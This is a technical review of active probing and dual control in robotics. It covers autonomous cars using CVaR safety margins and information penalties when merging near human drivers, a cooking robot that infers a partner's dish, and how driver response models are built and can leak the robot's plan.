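The safety margin uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) defines it alongside the simpler value at risk (VaR). At the 5% level, VaR is the loss that only the worst 5% of outcomes exceed, and CVaR is the average loss in those outcomes. Two manoeuvres can both have a VaR of 10 but CVaRs of 12 and 200, because CVaR depends on how bad the worst outcomes are.

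A common alternative is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object that it ignores by how much. VaR has the same weakness, and it can also understate combined risks. If a car passes two drivers with an independent 4% chance of a collision each time, the VaR of each pass is zero at the 5% level, but the chance of at least one collision is 7.8%, so the VaR of the two passes together is positive. By contrast, the CVaR of combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs.

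Wang and colleagues apply CVaR to the clearance between the vehicles, so the bad outcomes are the low values and CVaR is the average of the lowest 5%. They assume that the predicted clearance follows a bell curve. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation σ, then

CVaR = μ − 2.06σ

and the car should keep

CVaR ≥ h + κ(1/β − 1)

where h is a basic margin and κ sets how much the car adds for uncertainty. Since 1/β − 1 equals P, the addition is simply κP. Suppose h and κ are both 1 m and a plan has a mean clearance of 4 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, which gives a CVaR of 1.94 m. At a variance of 1, the car needs 2 m and the plan fails. If a probe halves the variance, the car needs 1.5 m and the same plan passes.

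A clearer belief also lets the car use up more of its spare margin at each step. The rule is soft because the planner can break it by accepting a penalty, whereas the safety filter in Hu and colleagues' work overrides any unsafe action.

CVaR loses most of its advantage over a chance constraint when the distribution is a bell curve. The curve's tail always has the same shape, so a limit on the 5% CVaR is equivalent to a chance constraint at about 2%. The difference Majumdar and Pavone describe appears only when the distributions for some manoeuvres have longer tails than others.

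The adaptive margin gives the car a second reason to probe. The planner predicts how clarity will change, so it can take into account that learning about the driver now will allow a smaller gap later. This reason would remain even if λ were zero. That makes the controller partly implicit, although the benefit of learning comes from a safety rule that the designer chose.

### A cap on the cost of probing

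Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the information penalty can add to the other costs. Let J(U) be the predicted cost of a plan U without the penalty, and A(U) the remaining ambiguity averaged over the plan. The car minimises J + λA. Its solver finds a plan U* whose total is within ε of the lowest possible. If U⁰ is the plan that minimises J alone, then

J(U*) + λA(U*) ≤ J(U⁰) + λA(U⁰) + ε

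and therefore

J(U*) − J(U⁰) ≤ λ[A(U⁰) − A(U*)] + ε

Ambiguity cannot be negative. If the driver's θ stays fixed, the predicted ambiguity also cannot rise above its present value, 1 − β. The bracket is therefore at most 1 − β, which gives

J(U*) − J(U⁰) ≤ λ(1 − β) + ε

When λ is 10, the car can give up at most 5 for information at a clarity of 0.5 and at most 1 at a clarity of 0.9, plus the solver error in each case.

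The proof relies only on the information term having a known upper bound, so other explicit methods have similar caps. For example, Sadigh and colleagues reward the expected fall in entropy, which can't exceed the entropy of the current belief. The cap also leaves out some of the probing. J includes the penalty for breaking the adaptive margin, so U⁰ may already contain a probe meant to loosen that margin.

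A second theorem compares the controller with one that knows θ. If the average remaining ambiguity per step is a, the expected extra cost per step is at most C₁a + C₂√a plus the average solver error, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Because of the square root, cutting the ambiguity to a hundredth cuts the second term only to a tenth. The theorem shows that the extra cost due to ambiguity disappears if the ambiguity does, but not that the car's actions will remove the ambiguity. A merge also lasts only about 60 steps, which is few for a long-run average to settle.

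### Drivers who change and estimates that are wrong

Both results assume that θ stays fixed during the encounter. Agrawal and Panagou show that if a hidden quantity drifts, clarity levels off below 1, at k/(1 + k), where k is larger when the sensors are good and the drift is slow. If k is 10, clarity never rises above 0.91, so the penalty never disappears. This is reasonable because a car should occasionally check on a person who might change. Wang and colleagues assume no drift, so clarity does not fall with time and there is little reason for their car to test the same driver again.

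In *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning*, Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers whose driving style changes. When a defensive driver became aggressive after seven seconds, the autonomous car's estimate reflected the change about 0.7 seconds later, and the car completed its merge. When the change came after two seconds, the car got only part of the way into the lane.

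The comparison with a controller that knows θ also assumes that the variance P is calibrated, meaning that the average squared error of the estimate is no larger than P. The cap on probing does not need this assumption, so it holds even when the car is badly wrong about the driver. The car calculates P with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a bell-curve belief. As in Hu and Fisac's planner, the formula for P does not include the driver's actual reaction, so if the driver does not fit the model, the car can have high clarity and a wrong estimate. It would then both stop probing and reduce its safety margin, whereas a fixed margin would stay in place.

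### Five controllers in two scenarios

Wang and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on a lane merge and an intersection without signals, each with one other vehicle. They compared it with four other methods, running 500 trials per method in each scenario. Three were Knaup and colleagues' sampling-based dual planner, Hu and Fisac's implicit planner with a safety filter, and Sadigh and colleagues' entropy-reward method. The fourth was a sampling planner that limits CVaR but does not actively learn about the driver.

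| Controller | Success, merge | Collisions, merge | Planning time, merge (s) | Success, intersection | Collisions, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-based | 94.6% | 1.2% | 0.32 | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| Sampling-based dual | 92.6% | 1.4% | 0.08 | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Implicit dual | 91.4% | 1.6% | 0.82 | 90.4% | 1.6% |
| Entropy reward | 86.6% | 3.0% | 1.24 | 84.4% | 3.2% |
| CVaR limit, no learning | 85.6% | 3.2% | 0.54 | 82.6% | 3.8% |

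The lead over the sampling-based dual planner is ten runs in the merge and eight at the intersection, which could easily be chance. The lead over the implicit planner is firmer, at 939 successes against 909 across both scenarios. The top three planners differ by only one or two collisions in each scenario. The sampling-based planner also merged faster, averaging 5.5 seconds against 6.0. It was the only one to finish planning within the 0.1-second time step, though only in the merge.

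Wang and colleagues reimplemented all four competing methods for this benchmark. They tuned three on separate runs but kept the published settings for the sampling-based dual planner, the closest competitor to their own method. For the implicit planner, they followed the original code but changed its model of how people respond.

The clarity scores suggest that some of the competing planners were not probing effectively. In the merge, clarity averaged 0.84 for the clarity-based controller, 0.62 for both the entropy-reward and implicit planners, and 0.65 for the planner that doesn't try to learn. On a separate measure of information gain, the entropy-reward and implicit planners did score higher than the planner that doesn't try to learn, but all three were far behind the clarity-based controller. A planner rewarded for information should not end up with a less clear belief than one that ignores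 information, so the result may be due more to the reimplementation or the tuning than to entropy rewards.

Part of the clarity may also come from a better view of the other vehicle. In this simulation, sensor noise depends on the relative position of the two vehicles, and the planner accounts for this. Halving the standard deviation of the noise makes an observation four times as informative about θ, the same improvement as doubling the strength of the driver's reaction. The car could therefore reduce its uncertainty about the driver by moving to where sensor noise is lower, without provoking any reaction. Repeating the benchmark with constant sensor noise would separate the two effects.

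Wang and colleagues also do not give the formula for how their simulated drivers respond, so it is hard to judge how closely the drivers match the planner's model.

### Safety term or information term?

An ablation, which removes parts of the controller to see what each contributes, suggests why it did well. Wang and colleagues ran 2,880 simulations across both scenarios, varying the car's initial uncertainty, the sensor noise and the driver's aggressiveness.

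| Variant | Success | Collisions | Average time (s) | Final clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 | 0.61 |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 | 0.58 |
| Information seeking, no adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 | 0.72 |
| Full controller | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 | 0.85 |

Only a minority of failures were collisions. With the fixed margin, the car failed in 13.3% of runs but collided in only 0.5%, so in most of the other failed runs it was probably waiting for a gap that met its margin. Certainty equivalence was fastest in successful runs but caused the most collisions, because it did not account for the chance that its estimate was wrong.

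The information-seeking variant succeeded only 1.5 percentage points more often than the fixed-margin one. If each variant had a quarter of the runs, chance could explain that difference. Adding the adaptive margin to information seeking raised success by another 4.7 points and more than halved the collision rate. The safety term therefore seems to account for more of the improvement than the information term.

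The adaptive margin also affects how much the car learns. Adding it raised final clarity from 0.72 to 0.85, nearly as large a rise as that from the fixed-margin variant to the information-seeking one. The car may have probed to loosen its margin, or the looser margin may have let it move to where it had a better view. The ablation does not include a variant with the adaptive margin but no information penalty, which would help to show how much probing the margin produces by itself.

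The benchmark is weak evidence that explicit dual control beats implicit dual control, because the two controllers also have different safety rules. The implicit planner's safety filter does not use the planner's belief about the driver, so the planner can never leave less room as it learns. The clarity-based controller has both an explicit reward for learning and a safety rule that makes learning useful. A fairer comparison would give the implicit planner the same adaptive margin.

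### Limiting probes by risk

Gadginmath and colleagues' car stops probing when the situation is dangerous, however much or little it knows about the driver. A separate program predicts three possible paths for each nearby vehicle. The car scores the risk of each path as

r = p(1 + e^(−cW))

where p is the path's predicted probability, W measures how far it is from the car's own path, and c is a constant. If r exceeds a threshold, the car receives no information reward for that path. Otherwise, the reward depends on how much the driver's choice of that path would change the car's belief.

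As printed, this switch can never operate. Neither p nor the exponential can exceed 1, so the risk is at most 2, but Gadginmath and colleagues list a threshold of 5. If they ran the simulations with those values, only the ordinary safety penalty limited the probing. The information reward had a weight of 0.1, and progress and safety each had a weight of 0.9.

The study does include a version of the same controller without probing. In 200 simulated lane changes among three other vehicles, the success rate rose from 82% without probing to 98% with it, and the average merging time fell from 7.2 to 6.9 seconds. The paper describes turning probing off by setting α₂ to zero, but α₂ is the safety weight in its notation, so this is probably a misprint for the information weight. If so, the 16-point gain in success is much more direct evidence for explicit probing than the clarity benchmark is.

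In the lane changes, the simulated drivers chose their actions using nearly the same kind of reward function that the car used to predict them. At an intersection, the simulator's own learned controllers drove the seven other vehicles, and success rose only from 93% to 96%. The car had less room to improve there, but a less accurate model of how the other vehicles respond may also have made its probes less useful.

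*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes an earlier design, and shares two authors with the work on the clarity-based one. Covariance steering means controlling the spread of a system's predicted states as well as their average. The car holds a belief about whether the driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and about how they might carry out each intention, such as yielding by slowing gradually or braking suddenly. The planner aims to reduce the entropy of this belief, although the printed formula has the opposite sign, and to steer the driver towards cooperative behaviour. It rejects any action whose CVaR exceeds a fixed limit.

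In this design, learning does not loosen the safety limit, so only the entropy term rewards probing for information. That term covers just one step, whereas the clarity penalty covers a plan of four to six seconds. The car's attempt to influence the driver also makes the results harder to interpret. In the merge that Chakravarty and colleagues describe in detail, the car first infers that the driver is aggressive, then neutral and finally cooperative. They attribute the later shifts to the driver changing behavior in response to the car, so the final belief reflects the car's influence as well as the information it gained.

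The car succeeded in 96% of merges and 94% of intersection crossings, over 500 runs of each. These rates are slightly higher than those of the clarity-based controller, which was tested with vehicles in the same speed ranges, but the later study did not compare the two controllers. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the average merge took 2.0 seconds in one study and 6.0 seconds in the other. Chakravarty and colleagues' simulated drivers also reacted predictably, which makes each reaction easier to interpret.

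Their benchmark also shows how much a method's score can depend on who runs it. In their simulations, Gadginmath and colleagues' controller succeeded in 92% of merges, compared with 98% in its own study. A planner that uses chance constraints and does not probe succeeded in 87%, compared with 62% in Gadginmath and colleagues' simulations. That 25-point difference is many times the clarity-based controller's 2-point lead over its closest rival.

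Chakravarty and colleagues report that their car sometimes crashed in dense, fast traffic. It had little room to make a useful probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and committed to unsafe manoeuvres. The CVaR limit offers little protection in such cases, because the car calculates the risk from the same mistaken predictions.

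## A cooking robot that steers its partner to a revealing choice

The cars described so far learn about a driver mostly by moving closer, which can slow the driver down or put both vehicles at risk. A cooking robot can sometimes learn as much by doing a useful job. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps prepare a meal without knowing which dish the person has in mind. It starts with steps that many dishes share, such as fetching water. The person is left with steps that only a few dishes need, so the step they choose narrows down which dish they are making.

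### Where the recipes diverge

The hidden state is the dish, which the person picks from a fixed list and does not change. For each dish, the robot has a set of sequences in which someone might make it. Ghose and colleagues call this set a policy bank. The robot's response model is the average over the set, π̄ᵢ(a | s, H), which gives the probability that someone making dish i would take action a next, given the physical state s and the history of actions H.

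The disagreement measure compares the predictions for every pair of dishes and adds up the differences:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), summed over all pairs of dishes i and j

D can be any symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. One example is total variation distance, which is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A critical decision point is a state where M exceeds a chosen threshold. The person's next action there depends on their goal, so their choice helps reveal it.

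Suppose the person's dish is either oatmeal or a parfait, with equal probability. Both need oats and a spoon. Oatmeal also needs water and salt, while the parfait needs yogurt and sugar. Nobody repeats a step, and the person picks at random from the steps their dish still needs. The person has just fetched the oats, and it is the robot's turn.

| Robot fetches | Needed for | Disagreement afterwards | Expected information |
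|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | both dishes | 1 | 1 bit |
| Salt | oatmeal only | 0.67 | 0.60 bits |

If the robot fetches the spoon, the person's next step has to be specific to their dish. If it fetches the salt, the person may fetch the spoon next, which fits either dish. The salt is also useless if they are making a parfait.

A planner that maximised information gain would also choose the spoon. A passive planner that averaged over its belief would too, because the spoon is certain to be useful and the salt has only a 50% chance. The robot gets the information as a side effect of choosing the most useful step, much as in Bar-Shalom and Tse's accidental learning. Planning to learn changes the robot's choice only when the most useful step differs from the one that leaves the person the most revealing choice.

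### Looking four actions ahead

The full kitchen has 30 recipes for pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits. The person and the robot take turns, one action each, starting with the person. On its turn, the robot builds a tree of the next four actions, its own and the person's. At each point it considers only the five actions that most often came next in a large sample of recipe sequences, so the tree has at most 625 possible futures. This pruning can leave out a rare action that would reveal the dish at once.

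The robot then scores each future. With the signs arranged so that a higher score is better, the formula is

score = 1 × G + 10 × (1 − S)

G, the generality score, estimates how often the planned actions appear in the policy bank, so it is high for actions that suit many dishes. S is the cosine similarity between the belief based on the person's past actions and the belief based on the planned actions. It is 1 when the beliefs match and falls as they diverge. The robot therefore favours actions that are widely useful and likely to change its belief.

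Ghose and colleagues print the formula as a quantity to minimise, with no minus signs, although they describe both terms as things to increase. A robot that followed the formula as printed would avoid widely useful actions. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar generality term an explicit minus sign, which supports the reading above.

The sign of the second term is less certain. Ghose and colleagues say the term should favour a change in belief, but they later say it keeps the robot's actions relevant to the person's likely goal, which would better fit a reward for similarity. If the robot was rewarded for similarity, only the generality score steered the person towards a revealing choice.

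The researchers chose the weights of 1 and 10 by trial. If two dishes are equally likely and a future would make the robot certain of one, S is 0.71 and the second term adds 2.9. If the future would only shift the belief to 60–40, the term adds 0.2. Which term dominates depends on the scale of G as well as the weights.

As in MPC, the robot takes only the first action of the best-scoring future and then replans. That future includes the person's replies, so the robot in effect assumes the person will reply in the way that suits the robot best. In the merge example, this would mean scoring a nudge at 4.93, its expected cost if the driver slows down, instead of 7.48, its average over both responses. Because the robot replans after every reply, a wrong forecast in a kitchen usually wastes only one turn.

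### Extra steps in the simulated kitchen

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot on all 30 recipes, with three trials of each. A recipe with no wasted steps took 18.7 steps on average. The simulated partners followed the same recipe model that produced the policy bank and made no mistakes, so the robot's response model was essentially correct, and every extra step was a wasted turn by the robot. Since the robot takes about half of all turns, the number of extra steps gives a rough estimate of how often it was wrong.

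| Planner | Extra steps | Share of the robot's turns wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.70 | 7% |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 | 55% |
| Critical decision points without action history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

With the full method, the robot typically made its first correct guess of the dish within the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the midpoint, both earlier than with any of the other planners.

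Removing the action history hurt performance more than switching to information gain. The version without history evaluates each state without considering the actions that led to it. In one trial on a physical robot, it fetched a glass and a mixing spoon, which no recipe uses together. It also considers only immediate information gain, so its shorter horizon may explain part of the loss. Even so, much of the full method's success seems to come from tracking which dishes are still possible, which a passive planner could also do.

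Ghose and colleagues ran an ablation in which the robot used each half of the score alone. Both versions did worse than the combination. With only the generality score, the robot predicted the dish well but wasted steps, because it avoided the specific actions needed to finish. With only the belief term, it wasted fewer steps but predicted the dish poorly. How well a robot predicts the goal is therefore not a reliable measure of how much it helps.

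### Baselines that back a favourite dish

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, designed Bayesian Delegation for a different problem, in which agents move at the same time around a small grid kitchen inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. Each agent knows the recipe, infers who is working on which part of it, and acts on the most likely division of labour. In the original tests, pairs using the method finished in 35 steps on average, compared with 71 for pairs in which each agent took whatever part it could finish fastest.

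To use the method as a baseline, Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to take turns and infer the recipe. Their version looks two actions ahead and rewards actions that match the most likely dish. The 11.0 extra steps are therefore a result for this adaptation, on a task the original method wasn't designed for.

The information-gain baseline looks four actions ahead, like the full method, but its task term also assumes that the single most likely dish is correct. Early on, that assumption is probably wrong. In the recipe list, 15 of the 30 dishes use tomato and only four use cheese. If all the dishes are equally likely, fetching a tomato has a 50% chance of being useful and fetching cheese has a 13% chance. A planner that averages over its belief would therefore score the tomato higher. One that assumes the dish is tomato and cheese pasta would score them equally, because that dish needs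 both.

Sadigh and colleagues' original entropy-reward method has no such term, because its task reward uses the whole belief. The cooking experiment compares planners that differ in both their task terms and their information terms, so the gap between 7.02 and 0.70 extra steps cannot be attributed to critical decision points alone. Testing the information-gain planner with the same generality score would show how much of the gap remains.

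The baseline's forecast of information gain may also be wrong. The network that predicts the dish takes a sequence of planned actions as input, which appears to include the robot's own actions. If so, the robot could become more certain of the dish just by planning to fetch an onion, since many dishes don't use one. Javdani's arm avoided this error by counting only the user's commands as evidence. In one physical trial, the information-gain robot did fetch an onion while the person was making a smoothie.

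The experiment also lacks a passive planner that does widely useful steps first, but results from the 2025 study hint at how one might perform. The robot in that study chooses actions by generality alone, considering only dishes that fit what the person has done. The score counts only the robot's turns, because counting the person's turns would favour futures in which the person takes the common steps and reveals little. With partners who kept to one dish, this robot made its last wrong guess around the midpoint. So did a passive Bayesian method, which chose actions similar to the person's latest one. Both settled on the right dish earlier than two methods that do plan in order to learn, the information-gain planner and the history-free version of critical decision points.

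Ghose and colleagues ran two trials with a physical robot arm, with one of the researchers as the partner. The partner said each action aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise it by sight, and the ingredients were artificial. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the robot using the full method began by fetching yogurt and water, and took one extra step. Bayesian Delegation took ten extra steps, and the other two planners took seven each. For a nut and chocolate parfait, the full method took three extra steps, Bayesian Delegation took ten, and the other two took eight each. These trials show that the planner can run on a real robot, but they give little evidence of how other people would respond, because the partner knew how the robot was meant to work.

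### Startling a hider

The idea of critical decision points first appeared in *Planning with Critical Decision Points*, in which Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues tested a robot in a competitive game of hide-and-seek. The robot tried to catch a hider, a second robot controlled by a person, that was following one of six to eight possible routes. Each robot could see the other only when the other came into its camera's view. The 2026 study presents the same experiments as a second use of the general method.

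Because the game takes place on a small map, the seeker can work out in advance where the routes diverge. It divides the map into a grid and marks the cells where the routes call for sufficiently different moves. Then it plans five moves ahead, using the cost

cost = (λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × distance from the hider to the nearest marked cell) / b

where the task cost is mainly the distance between the two robots, and b is the seeker's belief in the route it is considering. Here a lower cost is better. If the top of the fraction is 6, the cost is 10 for a route with a probability of 0.6 and 30 for one with a probability of 0.2, so the seeker concentrates on the likelier routes.

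When the hider spots the seeker, it makes a fixed evasive manoeuvre and then returns to its route. So the seeker shows itself to drive the hider towards a marked cell, then moves out of sight so that the hider's next move reveals the route.

In simulation, this seeker caught the hider faster than the two alternatives in all four environments. On physical robots, with a researcher controlling the hider, it took 27 steps on average over five trials of each of six routes. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that simply tried to get closer took 24 more. The latter kept startling the hider into manoeuvres that revealed nothing about its route. The researchers did not test a seeker that stayed out of sight while closing in, without planning to learn, which might have avoided much of that delay. A person who noticed the trick could also stop running away in the expected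 direction.

### Helpful probes and obstructive ones

The seeker learns by obstructing the hider, as Sadigh and colleagues' car learns by nudging into a driver's lane. The cooking robot instead learns by doing the common jobs itself. If the dish needs those jobs anyway, the person loses nothing and has no reason to resent the test.

Helpful probing also works with a simpler model of how people respond. To interpret the response to a nudge, a car needs a model of how attentive and distracted drivers react to being crowded. The cooking robot needs a model of which steps each dish requires and roughly what order people take them in. It does not have to predict whether someone will give way, get angry or treat its action as a bluff.

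However, the robot can run out of neutral work. By that stage in the parfait trial, the possible dishes differed only in their toppings, so the robot had to guess. It fetched strawberries and blueberries because it could not tell the nut and chocolate parfait from one that also had fruit. A car can nudge whenever there is room, but a merge offers hardly any neutral work that would reveal the other driver's intentions.

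The rules of the simulation also favour this kind of probing. Neither partner can wait or repeat an action, so once the robot has done the common steps, the person has to do a specific one. In a real kitchen, the person might stand back and let the robot fetch everything first. Every step takes the same time, so the robot loses no time by leaving specific steps until later. If one of the possible dishes needed an hour in the oven, waiting to find out which dish the person has in mind could delay the meal by more than a wrong guess would.

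### What disagreement leaves out

The disagreement measure gives every pair of goals the same weight, whatever the robot believes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 49% chance that the person is making oatmeal, a 49% chance of a parfait and a 2% chance of a stew. In one state, the parfait requires a different next action from the other two dishes, and in another state the stew does. Two of the three pairs disagree in each state, so M is 2 in both. But seeing the person's next action would provide 1 bit of information in the first state and only 0.14 bits in the second, because the robot is already almost sure that the dish is not a stew.

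Ghose and colleagues present this as an advantage, arguing that an information-gain planner may seek out states where it is uncertain even if those states are unlikely to reveal the goal. A correct calculation avoids this, because an action the partner would take under every goal provides no information. The problem is milder in the kitchen, where the score compares beliefs based on past and planned actions. In hide-and-seek, the marked cells stay the same even after the seeker has ruled out most routes.

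The disagreement measure also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. Mistaking a plain parfait for one with nuts could endanger someone with an allergy, while fetching an unnecessary spoon is harmless. The measure depends only on how different the next actions are, and the simulation counts either mistake as one extra step. Like an entropy reward, the measure does not reflect whether the answer would change how the robot helps.

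The person may also change their mind about which dish to make. The robot in the 2025 study flags a possible change when no dish on its list explains the actions it has been tracking. It then drops earlier actions, starting with the most specialised, until the remaining ones and the latest action fit some dish. Some earlier actions may still be useful for the new dish. For instance, someone who switches from a smoothie to a parfait can still use the yogurt. In simulations covering 870 pairs of dishes, this robot recovered from changes faster than the passive Bayesian method, including when partners made a mistake on 10% of their steps.

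All these versions need a complete list of goals. If someone is making a dish that is not on the list, the robot will still try to interpret their actions as steps toward a dish that is. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues tested robots with and without a list in the same 30-recipe kitchen. A planner that had the list and used critical decision points made 2.12 mistakes per meal, while an actions-only planner without the list made 11.75. The second planner chose actions by how predictable they were to a language model, so the missing list may explain only part of the difference.

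The same study introduced a robot that proposes possible dishes itself, using the person's actions and remarks such as "I want something sweet and healthy". Without a list of dishes, it made 4.90 mistakes per meal. When it could also ask questions, it asked about two per meal, whenever its uncertainty outweighed a preset penalty for interrupting. With the same small language model, asking raised the accuracy of its guesses about the dish from 57.5% to 75.2%, but reduced its mistakes only to 4.10 per meal. Much of what it learned by asking apparently did not change what it did next.

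## Where the response model comes from, and what a wrong one costs

The cooking robot's response model is mostly a set of recipes, which someone can write down and check. No such list exists for how drivers react to a nudge, so designers have to infer those reactions from recordings, borrow a traffic model, assume that drivers pursue certain goals, or have the robot learn the reactions during the encounter.

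### Working backwards from demonstrations

Sadigh and colleagues built their driver model with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. They recorded driving in a simulator and treated the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed, distance from the lane centre and closeness to other vehicles. The algorithm then searches for weights that give the recorded trajectories a higher reward than small variations on them.

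In an earlier example, a driver slows by 10k/(1 + k) m/s when a car comes all the way into the lane. If recorded drivers slow by 8 m/s, k must be 4. But if no car in the recordings ever leaves its lane, drivers keep to their preferred speed whatever k is. The recordings then fit the distracted driver (k = 0.25) as well as the attentive one (k = 4), so the car cannot learn from them how the two types would differ after a nudge.

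Sadigh and colleagues note that a designer could learn a reward function for each type of driver from demonstrations by drivers whose state had been measured, but they acknowledge that these functions may be hard to acquire and inaccurate. They modeled a distracted driver by lowering the generic model's weights on avoiding collisions, without using recordings of distracted people. Lower weights produce a driver who reacts promptly but weakly, whereas someone looking at a phone may brake as hard as anyone else, but a second late.

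### Rules, games and formulas

Rule-based models need much less data. Sunberg and Kochenderfer model freeway drivers who react to current gaps and speeds but don't anticipate the autonomous car's plan. These simulated drivers never crash, because the researchers found no suitable model of how people interact just before a collision. A planner using this model therefore cannot predict what happens when a probe goes badly wrong.

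Hu and colleagues' game-based model requires assumptions about what both sides want, but no recordings. The modelled driver anticipates the robot only by expecting it to play its side of the game. If a robot tests a person by departing from the game's solution, the person may react in a way that the solution does not cover.

Two-type formulas like Qi and colleagues' need no data. Zhu and colleagues use a similar one, in which drivers react only when the car enters a strip of road ahead of them. Both formulas add independent random noise at each step, which can make a car overconfident. Suppose a driver checks a mirror for two seconds, and each 0.2-second step favours "aggressive" over "cautious" by 3 to 2. Although the driver looked away only once, treating the ten steps as independent would raise the car's belief that the driver is aggressive from 50% to 98%.

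The cooking robot needs a recipe list and many sample sequences, which also train its goal predictor. The robot assumes that people do not anticipate what it will fetch.

### Learning during the encounter

A car can also start with a crude model and correct it as it drives. *Online Learning of Interaction Dynamics with Dual Model Predictive Control* (Baltussen, Lefeber and colleagues, 2024) does this with a Gaussian process, which predicts behaviour in a new situation from observations of similar ones. The prediction's variance grows as the situation becomes less like those already observed. Every quarter of a second, the car compares a following driver's actual speed with a constant-speed forecast and adds the difference to its data.

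In 51 simulated attempts to merge between two vehicles, a controller that always assumed constant speed succeeded 20 times. The learning controller succeeded 33 times with no earlier data, and 35 times when it started with 80 observations from a similar run. Average prediction error was 0.679 m/s with the constant-speed model, 0.645 m/s with online learning and 0.440 m/s with the earlier data. Online learning added 13 successes with only a small improvement in average accuracy. Its predictions before the merge were good enough for the controller to find a gap, but its error rose during the merge because it had no data on how that driver reacted to a car moving in.

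The model's idea of similarity matters most at that moment. With one noise-free observation, the remaining variance is

σ²(1 − e^(−d²))

where σ² is the variance before the observation and d is the difference between the two situations, measured in length scales that the designer chooses. Baltussen, Lefeber and colleagues set the length scale for sideways position to 5 m. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and nothing else differs, watching a driver while the car is in the next lane removes 61% of the variance about what that driver will do with the car directly ahead. Yet a driver who ignores a car in the next lane may brake hard for one in front, so the model can become confident just where its data are least relevant.

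This controller accounts for how its actions change the variance, but nothing in it encourages probing. A follow-up, *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok, 2025), uses the variance for active learning, so that the controller can steer towards states where the variance is high. If the unknown is a person's behaviour, those states include dangerous situations that the car has avoided so far, and a designer would have to keep the car out of them.

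| Source of the model | Example | Data it needs | Does the modelled person anticipate the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, altered by hand | Sadigh and colleagues | simulator driving | yes, knows the whole plan |
| Rules with free parameters | Sunberg and Kochenderfer | plausible parameter ranges | no |
| Noisily rational choice in a game | Hu and colleagues | assumed or learned goals | expects it to play its side of the game |
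| Two-type formula | Qi and colleagues | none | no |
| Recipes and a goal predictor | the cooking robot | recipe list and sample sequences | no |
| Gaussian process | Baltussen, Lefeber and colleagues | the current encounter | no |

The last column affects how the robot interprets a reaction. If the model assumes that drivers know the plan, an attentive person who brakes only after seeing the car move will look less attentive than they are.

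### Observed merges and deliberate ones

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain millions of real reactions, but they can overstate how often a merging robot would be given room, because drivers mostly choose to merge when they can see that someone is making room. Suppose half of all drivers make room whatever the merging driver does, and people merge ahead 80% of the time when they have room and 5% when they do not. Then 94% of the merges ahead in the recordings had room, but a robot that merged ahead without looking would have room only 50% of the time.

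The 94% is what an observer can infer from seeing a merge, while the 50% is what happens when someone imposes one. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) applies this distinction between observation and intervention, from the theory of causality, to robot planning. It criticises conditional behaviour prediction, the approach used in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). In this approach, a network takes the robot car's future trajectory as an input and predicts what other drivers will do, but it trains on recordings in which the car playing the robot was itself reacting to those drivers.

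Tang and colleagues demonstrate the error with two simulated cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first, but the robot accelerates hard anyway. The conditional model predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. It treats the acceleration as evidence of yielding because, under the driving rules in the example, a slower car would seldom accelerate like that unless the other was already giving way. When Tang and colleagues simulated the robot carrying out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and when they did, they began braking much later than predicted.

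In effect, the predicted human knows the robot's plan in advance. Sadigh and colleagues state this assumption in their equations, whereas here it comes from the data. Tang and colleagues propose a test for it. If a person can react only to what has already happened, the later part of the robot's plan should not improve predictions of the person's earlier movements.

They applied the test to Trajectron++, a well-known prediction network, using recorded city driving. Giving the network the robot's plan for the next six seconds improved its predictions of other road users' motion over the first two. Nearly two-fifths of that improvement came from the last four seconds of the plan, which nobody could have seen yet. Blocking the input that leaked this information reduced the contribution of those four seconds to about zero.

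Ordinary accuracy scores did not expose the fault. On one standard measure, the leaking network was 13.4% better than a network that received no plan, while the corrected network was only 4.8% better. The leaking network scored higher because the test recordings contain the same correlation as the training data, so a designer who chose by that score would pick it.

Removing the leak still leaves causes that the sensors miss. If a driver waves another car in and the recording doesn't show the wave, a network may attribute the yielding to that car's movement. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) makes a similar simplification on purpose. Its planner predicts what a driver would do if the robot were absent and attributes any departure from that prediction to the robot. The paper concedes that the driver may really be braking for someone three cars ahead.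 If the robot has just nudged to test the driver, the planner would mistake that braking for yielding to the nudge.

### Networks that take the robot's plan as input

Recent predictors avoid the leak by generating traffic one step at a time. At each step, the planner inserts the robot's planned position, and the network predicts everyone's next movement from what has happened so far. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts an existing network, SMART, in this way without retraining it, so SMART keeps its accuracy on ordinary driving. Tang and colleagues had suggested much the same approach, training a joint model of all the vehicles and then intervening on the robot's part of it.

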